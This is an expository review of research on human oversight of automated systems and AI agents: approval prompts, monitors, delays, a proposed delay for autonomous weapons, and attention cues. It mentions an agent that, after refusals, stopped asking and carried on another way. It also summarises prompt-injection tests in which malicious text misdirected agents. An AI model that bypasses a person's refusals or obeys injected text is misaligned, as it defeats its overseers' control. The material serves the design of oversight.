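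People may not be good at choosing the tiers themselves, and leaving a decision to a prompt helps only if they can judge the action when asked. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan (not the study with trainee teachers) in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either asking about each action or automated review. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", then explicitly approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

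### Consequences in place of commands

Hossain and colleagues tested how the content of a prompt affects that judgement. They gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests would break the user's original instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
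|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to 76% with the consequence screen. In the invoice case, that screen showed a quotation from the user's instructions and a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It did not indicate whether sending the attachment would break the instructions, so the person still had to decide.

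Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by a further eight percentage points, but with only 20 people per group this could be chance. The reorganisation did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the consequence screen.

Participants judged requests better with the consequence screen, but they took twice as long as with the short description, so 100 requests would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. People will not keep that up for every file an agent edits, so detailed prompts work best when there are fewer of them. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. An office worker who sees one bad request a month might soon skim the consequence screen too.

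Mistakes on a consequence screen are hard to notice, because someone who reads that a command will delete three temporary files has no reason to look for a fourth. The summaries in this experiment were correct, and Hossain and colleagues say the next step is to test whether people notice wrong ones. They recommend linking every statement to the recorded events behind it and showing where the record is incomplete. The record should come from software that observes the agent's actions, since a mistaken or manipulated agent may describe them wrongly.

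### Letting software do the screening

Automated screening removes most prompts by having software check each action before it runs. Anthropic introduced it in Claude Code in March 2026 and made it the default on several plans in August. The company says its own and outside research suggests this is safer than how a typical user handles prompts, though that is a modest standard given how often users had switched the prompts off.

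Hossain and colleagues also ran their monitoring software without any human reviewer. In 120 runs where malicious text tried to misdirect an agent, the agent carried out an unauthorised action 52 times without the monitor and 6 times with it. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the monitor, each agent completed only four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. When the researchers gave the monitor an incomplete record of events, it found 64% of the violations that depended on several steps, down from 86%.

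Screening works at the agent's speed and without fatigue. But the user no longer sees what the software lets through, and may not learn why it blocked something. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that offered little transparency or control. Wang and colleagues add that the same malicious text may fool both an agent and the AI model checking it.

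Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the person only the cases the monitor cannot decide, with a statement of what evidence is missing. This would make good use of human judgement, but the remaining prompts would be harder than the ones removed, so each would need more time and a better screen.

### One prompt, rewritten

Suppose an agent manages an online shop's server. The disk is nearly full, and the owner has told the agent to free up space by deleting temporary files. The agent finds a clean-up script and asks permission to run it. A designer could improve the approval prompt in stages.

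| Stage | Text on the screen | What the owner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Vague question | "Allow?" | What she is agreeing to |
| Command | "Allow python3 cleanup.py --days 30?" | What the script deletes |
| Effect | "This will delete 1,452 files: 1,240 temporary files and 212 customer photos. You asked for temporary files only." | Whether she can get the photos back |
| Reversibility | "No backup contains the photos. Nobody can restore them." | How long she has, and what happens if she does nothing |
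| Deadline | "Answer by 14:20. If you don't, the agent will delete nothing. The disk will be full at about 14:50, and the shop will stop taking orders." | Whether the file counts are right, unless she can open the list |

She can see the problem in the third line and how serious it is in the fourth. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how, because practitioners already consider this when they decide. If there were a backup, the prompt should show its age and how long a restore would take.

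The owner can see from the deadline what will happen if they don't reply and what a delay would lead to. Here they can let the request expire and still have half an hour to clear some space by hand. When there are several minutes to think, a clock time is better than a visible countdown, which can rush people, as it did in Haduong and Smith's experiment.

Button labels can help make the owner think about what she is approving. Instead of "Allow" and "Deny", the buttons could read "Delete all 1,452 files", "Delete only the temporary files" and "Delete nothing". She cannot choose sensibly without understanding the effect, and the second option completes the task without deleting the photos.

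A refusal needs a clear scope too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and he could not tell whether it was still staying within his limits. The shop's prompt could therefore specify that choosing the temporary files also forbids deleting the photos by any other method.

The complete prompt takes perhaps half a minute to read and consider. If the owner has only ten seconds, the screen should show the effect and the default, and put the rest behind a link.

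### When friction does harm

An emergency stop should work on the first press. If the button on a factory robot opened a box asking "Are you sure?", the arm would keep moving while the worker read it. That delay could kill someone, whereas an accidental stop usually just means restarting the machine. Designers can prevent accidental presses with a raised collar around the button, without slowing the person down. Any confirmation should come when someone restarts the machine.

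Friction also favours whatever happens if the person does nothing. In approval mode, requiring a typed reason before "approve" keeps the machine waiting a little longer. In veto mode, requiring one before "reject" makes it more likely that the machine will act before the person has finished typing. Copying the requirement from the approval screen to the veto screen would therefore weaken the veto while appearing to make it more careful. An organisation that wants reasons for rejections should ask for them after the rejection has taken effect.

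La Rosa and Beretta note that methods such as having the person answer before seeing the software's answer can be ineffective or counterproductive when time is critical, and that too much friction leads to frustration and habituation. Whether a step fits in the available time depends on how much it adds to the work the person must do anyway. The drone operator from the earlier example has seven seconds to spare after identifying the vehicle, and typing a reason why the software might be wrong could take ten. Pressing one key for "launcher", "ambulance" or "can't tell" before the software's label appears might add only one second, because the operator has to identify the vehicle anyway.

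## Delaying the machine on purpose

A deliberate delay makes the machine wait but, unlike friction, gives the person nothing extra to do. The person can spend the pause checking the machine's work or looking at their phone. How useful the pause can be depends on what the machine delays.

| What the machine delays | What the person can do meanwhile | How the time goes to waste |
|---|---|---|
| Its advice | Study the evidence and reach an answer of their own | They answer and move on before the advice appears |
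| Its action | Check the proposed action and stop it | Nobody is looking when the pause begins |
| Every step of its work | Follow the work and step in at any point | Most steps were harmless, and attention wanders |

Delaying advice is similar to asking people to answer first, but it doesn't require them to answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this delay with time-critical medical cases. Participants chose an answer and moved on to the next case before the advice appeared in 103 of the 306 decisions where it would have been correct, and in 31 of the 102 where it would have been wrong.

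People who did see the advice seldom changed their minds. When correct advice appeared after a wrong answer, people corrected the answer 15 times and kept it 51 times. After incorrect advice, they switched to a wrong answer only twice. Delayed advice seems to lose influence whether it is good or bad, so the delay suits software that is often wrong better than software that rarely is.

What the software shows after the pause also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants gave their own answer and then read an explanation of why the AI's choice was supposedly better. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who got an ordinary explanation without answering first. The researchers suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of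 answering first.

A delayed action gives the person time to see the machine's proposal and stop it. Examples are the drone's veto window and an outbox that holds an agent's emails for a minute. The person doesn't need an opinion beforehand, but they do need to be there during the delay, or the action will go ahead without their review.

Slowing every step lets a person follow how the machine reaches a result. Bainbridge thought people could do this only if the machine worked at a speed they could understand. But slowing every step also delays the safe ones. If a coding agent runs 300 commands in a session and pauses for one second before each, the pauses add five minutes. Holding only the three riskiest commands for 20 seconds each adds one minute and gives a person much more time to review each of them.

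People may also stop watching a slow machine. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), named for the awkward length of many waits for software agents, introduces an assistant called Sidecar to help people use that time. Sidecar kept people focused on their task but added to their mental load. This makes it poorly suited to a supervisor, who will need spare mental capacity when the agent proposes something dangerous.

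### Do people judge a slower algorithm better?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). In a series of online and in-person experiments, people made simple visual judgements with advice from an algorithm, whose response speed varied between groups. When the algorithm responded more slowly, people followed an accurate one more and an inaccurate one somewhat less.

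A supervisor needs to reject wrong advice while still accepting right advice. This combination is unusual. In *Raising the Stakes*, people who deliberated longer rejected more of both. Park and colleagues found improvement on both counts, but it was weaker for rejecting wrong advice, which matters most for catching errors. People followed the bad algorithm only "somewhat less".

Interviews with the in-person participants suggest why the wait helped. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports that many voluntarily used it to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's, which is what cognitive forcing makes people do.

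Whether a delay helps probably depends on the task. People can form an estimate from a picture in a few seconds, so even a short pause gives them time to do so. Park and colleagues suggest that slower responses may also be worthwhile for decisions such as whether to grant someone parole. But a parole board member needs to read the case file, and ten more seconds in front of a progress bar would help very little with that.

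People can also trust an algorithm less when it is slow. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first two, about 300 people each imagined being a university admissions officer or a sales officer who had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. Each person read six cases, three in which the prediction came "immediately" and three in which it came after "a long pause", or words to that effect.

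People rated the algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate than its fast ones, but rated the colleague's slow predictions as more accurate. The differences were small, about 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations. People thought both the colleague and the algorithm were working harder when they were slow. They took effort as a good sign in the colleague because they thought predicting was hard for a person, but not in the algorithm because they thought it was easy for a computer. In a later study with money at stake, people were also more willing to rely on an algorithm's sports predictions when the predictions came quickly.

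These results conflict with those of Park and colleagues less than they seem to. In the first two studies by Efendić and colleagues, participants saw either no prediction or a random number. Since no prediction was right or wrong, the ratings cannot show whether people became better at spotting errors. Participants also only read about a pause, so they got no extra time to think.

The kind of task may explain the rest of the difference between the studies. Efendić and colleagues reasoned that slowness could improve people's opinion of an algorithm on tasks they consider hard for computers. Their example was image recognition, which was hard for algorithms at the time, and Park and colleagues used visual tasks. Experience also matters, because people who saw only slow predictions from an algorithm rated them worse as the study went on. A pause that prompts reflection at first might only irritate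 people after several weeks of use.

### Better ratings, same behaviour

Chatbots now routinely make people wait, because some models work longer on an answer before replying. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how this wait affects people. They had 240 Americans do three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. Each person waited about 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to begin, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

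| | 2 s | 9 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness of the answers, out of 7 | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Noticed a delay* | 27% | 66% | 82% |

*Averaged across the two types of task, rounded.

People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did. The 9-second group also rated the answers as more useful than the 2-second group did (6.44 against 6.19), but the 20-second group did not rate them significantly higher. Ratings of trust in the information did not differ significantly.

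However long the delay, people sent about the same number of requests, copied about the same amount of text and almost never revised a request. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions, and all five were in the 9-second groups. People could do little on the screen while they waited, since it showed a pulsing cursor and disabled most of the controls until the answer began.

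In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found an even larger effect of presentation on a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer, which typically appeared in full within 0.3 seconds, while a fresh answer took about 4 seconds. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors had watched it being written and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also seven percentage points more likely to call it incorrect when it appeared at once.

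Among answers that visitors watched being written, slower ones did not get detectably more votes, and each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Follow-up questions are one way to probe a doubtful answer, so waiting may even reduce scrutiny.

Chen and colleagues connect their result with the "labor illusion", people's tendency to value a service more when they can see it working. They describe experiments from 2011 in which people thought more highly of a simulated travel website if they watched it search, regardless of how many sites it searched.

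Trusting a machine more does not give a person more control, because the trust extends to its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Suppose a machine gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts 80% of them whether or not they are right. She accepts 72 of the 90 right answers and catches 2 of the 10 errors. If a pause makes the machine seem more thoughtful and she starts accepting 90%, she accepts 81 right answers, which may improve her overall results, but she catches only 1 error. A pause gives her more control only if she uses it to find out which answers are wrong.

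Tan and colleagues warn that an artificial pause can look like deliberation and lead people, especially novices, to credit the software with reasoning it has not done. They recommend telling users when a designer has set the timing on purpose, or letting users control it. A pause meant for checking should also give users something to check and a button that stops the action. For example, the message "Sending in 20 seconds. Check the recipient" with a cancel button would work better than an animation of a machine thinking.

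### When a delay is worth its cost

Whether to delay an action is partly a question of arithmetic. Imagine that an online shop has gone offline and an AI agent has found a fix. Holding the fix back for *d* seconds gives an engineer time to check it, while the shop continues to lose sales. The delay pays when

*p* × *c*(*d*) × *L* > *k* × *d*.

Here *p* is the chance that the fix is wrong, *c*(*d*) is the share of wrong fixes the engineer catches because of the delay, *L* is the loss from one wrong fix, and *k* is the loss from each second of waiting. The left side is the average loss the delay prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes.

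The figures below are invented. One fix in 100 is wrong, a wrong fix costs £10,000 in corrupted orders, and the shop loses £2 of sales a second.

| Delay | Wrong fixes caught | Loss prevented | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 10% | £10 | £10 | Breaks even |
| 20 s | 50% | £50 | £40 | Gains £10 |
| 60 s | 60% | £60 | £120 | Loses £60 |

In this example the engineer catches little in five seconds because she has barely opened the alert. By 20 seconds she has read the fix and seen the obvious mistakes. She would not find most of the remaining errors in a minute either. In the last 40 seconds she catches another tenth of the wrong fixes, which is worth £10, but waiting those 40 seconds costs £80.

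A delay can pass this test without being the best choice. If the agent were wrong 3% of the time, a 60-second delay would bring a net gain of £60, but a 20-second delay would bring £110. If instead a wrong fix cost £100,000, the 60-second delay would be slightly better, with a net gain of £480 compared with £460. Long delays make the most sense when mistakes are very costly and people keep finding more of them as time passes.

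The hardest figure to obtain is *c*(*d*). A company could plant wrong fixes among real ones and count how many its engineers stop at different delays. The engineers must be doing their ordinary work during the test, because volunteers waiting for the alert would catch more than an engineer in a meeting. The figure can also fall over time. If the agent delays every trivial fix, approval fatigue will set in and the engineer will let the countdown run out.

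The test leaves out correct fixes that she stops by mistake. If she stopped 2% of them and each mistake cost £1,000, that would add about £20 to the average cost of the delay, and the 20-second pause would lose money too. The test also assumes that each second of delay costs the same. For a ship under missile attack, the first few seconds of delay might do almost no harm, but one more second might lose the ship.

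### Five seconds before a lethal strike

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

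ARI first argues that current policy is vague. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define them, so an operator who merely glances at a recommendation may satisfy the rule. A numerical requirement would be harder to evade, and it would make human involvement the default, so anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify doing so.

The five-second figure comes largely from research on drivers. ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, gain a good deal more up to about seven seconds, and benefit less from extra time after that. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* sets an upper limit of about ten seconds, based on research into how soldiers tell friend from foe. Five seconds falls between the three-second minimum and this upper limit.

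The evidence supports this range less well than ARI suggests. Its main source on driving is the 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road. Their accuracy in placing the vehicles levelled off only at 7 to 12 seconds, and they needed longer still to judge relative speeds. They were already watching the screen and did not have to notice an alert. The upper limit rests on a different kind of delay. Soldiers in that research identified others less well when position reports reached them about ten seconds late, because the information was out of date. An operator with a live picture can learn more by waiting, so the finding doesn't show that thinking for longer than ten seconds is harmful.

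One objection is that a weapon defending against incoming missiles cannot wait. Some systems that protect tanks destroy an approaching rocket within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to contribute anything. ARI accepts this and exempts them, since the available time depends on physics. But its leading example of failed supervision is the Patriot, an air-defence system whose operator had less than ten seconds before it hit a British Tornado jet in 2003. An exemption for urgent missile defence might well cover the Patriot, and then the rule would not apply to the case ARI uses to justify it.

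Opponents may also be faster. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence company, argue that adversaries may not accept the limits America sets itself, and that restraint which only slows American forces may not reduce harm. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against weapons that engage at machine speed. But it argues that American forces already cope with slow data links, that even fast air-defence systems leave their supervisors a few seconds, and that commanders could use the waiver.

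The waiver addresses the military objection but somewhat weakens the proposal. Commanders would have most reason to use it in fast fighting, which is also when operators are most likely to accept a recommendation without checking it. Having to notify Congress might discourage routine waivers, but only if someone in Congress reads the notices and asks questions.

A third objection is that five seconds is too short to verify a target. The drone operator from earlier takes six seconds to notice an alert, so the window would close before they had looked at the image. An operator who was already watching would still need 15 seconds to identify the vehicle. Wesley and Poynton similarly write that when a tired soldier has only seconds to confirm what the software has found, the click may "become a ritual".

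ARI replies that five seconds is a minimum, and that the armed forces could require longer where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. It calls time "necessary but insufficient" and asks for training and for displays that show the basis of a recommendation. This is a fair defence of having some minimum, since no training can help an operator who has no time at all, but a weaker defence of setting it at five seconds. A manufacturer could build a weapon with a five-second window and cite the law as evidence that this is enough. Congress could avoid this by requiring each window to match the time trained operators need to identify that kind of target without the software's help.

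The rule would also have to specify what happens if the operator does nothing. A weapon that waited five seconds and then fired could satisfy a rule that set only a minimum delay. ARI intends a stricter rule, since its report treats human authorisation as the normal case. In ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the group and two allied organisations told Congress that a human operator must approve each target with "enough time and information". Under that requirement, the weapon must not fire if the operator does nothing, but the letter does not specify how many seconds the operator should have.

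The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, which three members of the U.S. House introduced in July 2026, leaves both points open. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, which could mean approval mode, veto mode or a decision made hours earlier. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This check would usually take longer than five seconds, but it could raise the catch rate more than a fixed pause because it gives the operator evidence that the software did not produce.

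Wesley and Poynton would rather have the commander make the judgement earlier. In their example, a commander authorises a system to attack armoured vehicles in a defined area for one hour, and sets in advance how confident the software must be and when it must abort. Under this boxed autonomy, the commander can take as long as necessary to set the limits, but conditions may change afterwards. Wesley and Poynton accept that weapons used in populated areas or against individual people need the most direct human review. In many of those cases, a few more seconds would do little harm and a mistake could kill civilians, so by the test for delays, a window much longer than five seconds would often be justified.

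## Directing the operator's attention

Delays give an operator more time, but some of it goes to finding what needs to be judged. A drone operator who needs 15 seconds to identify a vehicle may spend several of them searching the image for it. Attention guidance shortens this search. It uses display features or signals, such as a red box on a video, a warning tone or a vibrating seat, to lead the operator to what most needs checking.

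### What a marker saves and what it hides

Suppose the drone's image has 12 areas where a vehicle could be, each takes a second to check, and the operator has six seconds to search. Without help, they can check half the areas and will find the vehicle half the time.

Now suppose the software marks one area and is right 80% of the time. The operator looks there first. If the area is empty, they have five seconds left for the other 11, so their chance of finding the vehicle is

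0.8 + 0.2 × 5/11 ≈ 0.89.

The marker raises the overall chance of finding a vehicle from 50% to 89%. For vehicles that the software failed to mark, the chance falls from 50% to 45%, because the operator spends a second looking in the wrong place. If the operator stops searching after checking the marked area, they still find 80% of all vehicles but no longer catch any that the software missed.

*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) links people's tendency to stop searching early to how relevant a marker is to the search. A marker that usually helps may therefore make people more likely to stop early than one they have learned to ignore.

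Software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays creates the same problem. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people search a marked area first and search the rest less, so they find more when the mark is right and miss more when it is wrong. A wrong mark may also affect judgement. In one experiment, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the scan had an incorrect mark, although this did not appear in every study.

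One remedy is to let people search before the computer's marks appear. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared this with showing the marks from the start. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, with little increase in false alarms. The results did not support critics' expectation that people would search carelessly first and rely on the marks to catch what they missed.

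When the marks were right, however, people missed 11% of the cancers if they searched first and 6% if they saw the marks immediately. If 80% of marks were right, searching first would have to cut misses by at least 20 percentage points when the marks were wrong to make up for this difference. If 90% were right, it would have to cut them by at least 45 points. Showing the marks immediately therefore becomes more attractive as the software improves, and also as the response window shrinks, because searching first takes time.

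### The luggage-screening experiment

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) studied what happens when people have too little time to search everywhere. They asked 45 people with no screening experience to look for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much they searched. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Everyone judged 120 bags alone and 120 with an automated aid that was right 85% of the time. Half the bags contained a weapon.

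The aid put a red or green frame around the whole image to indicate a threat or no threat, but did not mark a location. Guidance about location came from the bags, because 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds per bag | 90.4% |
| 5 seconds per bag | 83.7% |
| Without the aid | 88.3% |
| With the aid | 86.3% |
| Weapon in the usual quarter* | 90.6% |
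| Weapon elsewhere* | 88.3% |

*Only bags that contained a weapon.

Time pressure mainly made people miss weapons. The five-second group was 9.4 percentage points less accurate on bags with a weapon and 4 points less accurate on safe bags. The researchers counted late answers as "safe", which probably accounts for some of the extra misses.

People were less accurate with the aid than without it. Based on the published averages, they were right about 90% of the time on bags with a weapon, with or without the aid, but the aid lowered their accuracy on safe bags from about 87% to 83%. Eight of every nine errors the aid made were false alarms, and people sometimes followed them. People also uncovered less of the safe bags when they had the aid. The five-second group relied on it no more than the ten-second group did, whereas rushed participants in the drone experiment by Rice and colleagues relied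 more on their aid. Rieger and colleagues suggest that their own time limits were milder and that people had little reason to depend on an aid they could outperform.

The weapon's location affected accuracy only when time was short. The five-second group was 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in the usual quarter, while the ten-second group did equally well wherever it was. Both groups found weapons in the usual quarter faster (2.7 seconds against 3.0) and after uncovering less of the image (26% against 30%), and neither advantage differed significantly between the groups. This fits the calculation about the drone. A good starting point shortens the search for everyone, but people with time to look everywhere can still find the weapon without one.

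The experiment had no condition in which weapons were spread evenly, so we can't separate how much accuracy people gained in the usual quarter from how much they lost elsewhere. At an airport the loss would matter more, because a smuggler can choose where to put a knife. Participants could also safely stop searching once they found a weapon, because no bag contained more than one. A drone operator who sees a missile launcher inside the red box has to keep looking, because there may be an ambulance beside it.

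### Sight, sound and vibration

A red box doesn't help an operator who is looking at another screen. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner when the takeover request used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. The estimates for sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

A 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, found much smaller differences.

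| Type of takeover request | Talking on the phone | Watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

In these results, operators responded at most 0.24 seconds faster to sound than to a visual request. Individual times varied by about a second around each average, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. The clearest pattern is that two kinds of signal worked better than one, while adding a third brought no further improvement.

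The advantage of sound and vibration over visual signals probably depends on where the driver is looking. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* points out that visual signals are less effective when another task occupies the driver's eyes. A driver reading a magazine may not see a light on the dashboard, but one watching a film would be unlikely to miss a message in the middle of the screen.

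Sound and vibration are better at getting attention than at conveying what is wrong. According to *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), people in earlier research sometimes misread what a vibration meant or which place it referred to. A sensible interface therefore uses a sound or vibration to make the operator look up and a picture to show where to look.

### Do head-up displays save time?

A head-up display puts information on the windscreen, so the driver can read it without looking down. *Are Warnings Suitable for Presentation in Head-Up Display?* (Niu, Gao and Shi, 2024) combined 33 articles on driving. Drivers reacted faster to head-up warnings than to warnings displayed lower down, but more slowly than to vibration. Head-up warnings had no general advantage over sound. They worked best in non-critical situations and when the symbol identified the specific hazard.

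In a review of 51 takeover studies by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, announced by the Athens road safety observatory NRSO, head-up displays were associated with 14.8% shorter takeover times. This figure calls for caution because it comes from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor by comparing different studies. *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, by Sekadakis, includes the equation with effects in seconds, and dividing these by the review's percentages shows how the seconds and percentages are related.

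| Factor | Effect in seconds | Effect in per cent | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-up display | −0.934 | −14.8% | 6.3 s |
| Takeover alert | −4.081 | −64.7% | 6.3 s |
| Urgent request | +2.318 | +36.7% | 6.3 s |
| Each extra lane | +0.898 | +14.2% | 6.3 s |

The percentages appear to be based on a takeover time of 6.3 seconds, more than twice the 2.72-second average that Zhang and colleagues found. An engineer who applied 14.8% to a three-second takeover would expect to save 0.4 seconds, but the equation predicts a saving of 0.9 seconds.

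The larger problem is that studies with head-up displays may differ from the others in many ways, such as the road, the drivers or what the drivers were doing. The 14.8% is a correlation across studies, so it does not establish what would happen if a manufacturer added a head-up display to a particular car. The equation also associates urgent requests with slower takeovers, which is a reason for caution because Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made drivers faster, both within experiments and between them.

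A faster takeover is not always the aim. In a simulator experiment, Sekadakis compared a basic interface with one that combined images, sounds, vibration and eye tracking. Drivers using the richer interface noticed the takeover request sooner but took longer to complete the takeover, and they had fewer close encounters with other vehicles. They seem to have used the time gained by noticing sooner to take over more carefully.

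### Views for remote driving

A remote driver needs guidance all the time, because cameras miss much of what a person in the car would notice. Video has no depth, so distances are hard to judge, and darkness or glare can hide an obstacle. The interface can mark hazards on the video, which has the same risks as marking an X-ray. It can also draw the vehicle's predicted path over the road. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) cites earlier work in which such paths improved operators' performance and confidence. A path also directs attention without requiring the system to decide what counts as a hazard, since the operator can check everything along it.

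A bird's-eye view of the vehicle makes distances easier to judge. However, in a 2023 study by Boker and Lanir, it sometimes made important features harder to detect. The study's 150 participants watched scenes without driving.

Kuczma and colleagues tested whether this also holds when people are driving. Eighteen people, mostly students, steered a real car-sized vehicle by remote control around a 40-metre course with cones, a parking space and a stop line. Each drove one lap with each of three displays: video from three cameras, a raised view built from a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), and front video combined with a lidar view from directly above.

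| Average result | Cameras | Lidar | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Usability, out of 100 | 65 | 51 | 78 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 43 | 48 | 35 |

People found the combined display significantly easier to use than either of the others. They also drove significantly faster with it than with lidar alone, but not significantly faster than with cameras. The camera display had the fewest collisions, though the differences were not significant. Kuczma and colleagues conclude that the combined display "maximizes safety margins", which is more than these results support. The results better support their finding that lidar alone is hard to drive with, because it shows how far away an object is but doesn't show clearly what the object is.

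All three displays included the predicted path, so the trial could not measure its effect. The course had no moving traffic, and participants were already driving when each lap began. A remote operator alerted by a stranded car first has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene, and a display that is good for steering around cones may not be the best for that.

To reduce clutter in the lidar views, the software removed points it classed as ground, using a height threshold of 20 centimetres. A filter like this could also remove a low object lying in the road. Operators may notice a missing marker on a video because they can still see the object, but they cannot notice an object that the filter has removed from the lidar view.

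### Time bars and eye trackers

When several things need attention, the operator also has to know how long each can wait. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested an adaptive drone control station with four additions meant to help with this. Thirty volunteers with an average age of 23 supervised six simulated drones. Whenever a drone entered a target zone, they had to find a target in a photograph and click the right button before the drone left. They did this 170 times in each of two ten-minute sessions, one with a standard station and one with the adaptive one.

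The standard station already had a bar for each drone's remaining time. In the adaptive version, the bar on the map and part of the drone's control panel turned red when five seconds or less remained. The panel also showed the remaining time as a number. The fourth addition used an eye tracker to help recommend which drone to deal with next.

| | Standard | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
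| Tasks completed in time | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Tasks completed wrongly* | 6.9% | 7.0% |

*Calculated from the two rows above it, using unrounded figures.

The adaptive station helped people reach about three more tasks in time, but they gave wrong answers as often as before. This is to be expected, because attention guidance can bring a person to the right picture sooner without making them better at judging it.

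The experiment provides little evidence about eye tracking, because only one of the four additions used it and participants used all four together. They rated the colour change on the control panel most helpful, followed by the number and then the gaze-based recommendation. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because Lim and colleagues say in one place that everyone used the standard station first, although they say in another that the order was random.

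A countdown bar that turned red with five seconds left suited a task that took about three seconds. The same warning would come far too late for a drone operator who needs six seconds to notice an alert and 15 to identify a vehicle. That operator's bar should change colour with at least 21 seconds left.

Sound can convey the remaining time to someone who isn't looking. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers could sleep in a simulator until the car raised the reclined seat and a voice announced that automation would end in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five, after which the car stopped. A visible countdown can rush people into answering early, as in Haduong and Smith's experiment. Frequent tones might do the same, but that risk is probably acceptable for a driver who has just woken up.

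Eye trackers have a more direct use in military command simulations. In *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), a commander who did not look at an important event, such as the loss of a drone, got a warning message and a blinking red box. Another version added a beep and a spoken message. To avoid clutter, nothing appeared if the commander was already looking at the right place. *Eyes on the Mission* reports that such guidance improved commanders' performance and made their visual search more efficient.

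This method can fail because people can look at something without taking it in. A commander staring at the right part of the map while thinking about a radio message gets no cue. For important events, the system could also require a response, such as a key press, and repeat the cue if none comes.

Showing people where they have already looked seems less useful. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* explains that the idea is appealing because people remember poorly which areas they have searched. But Rieger and colleagues cite two studies in which people received this information during a search, and it helped in neither. With the military cues, by contrast, the software had information about an event the person had missed.

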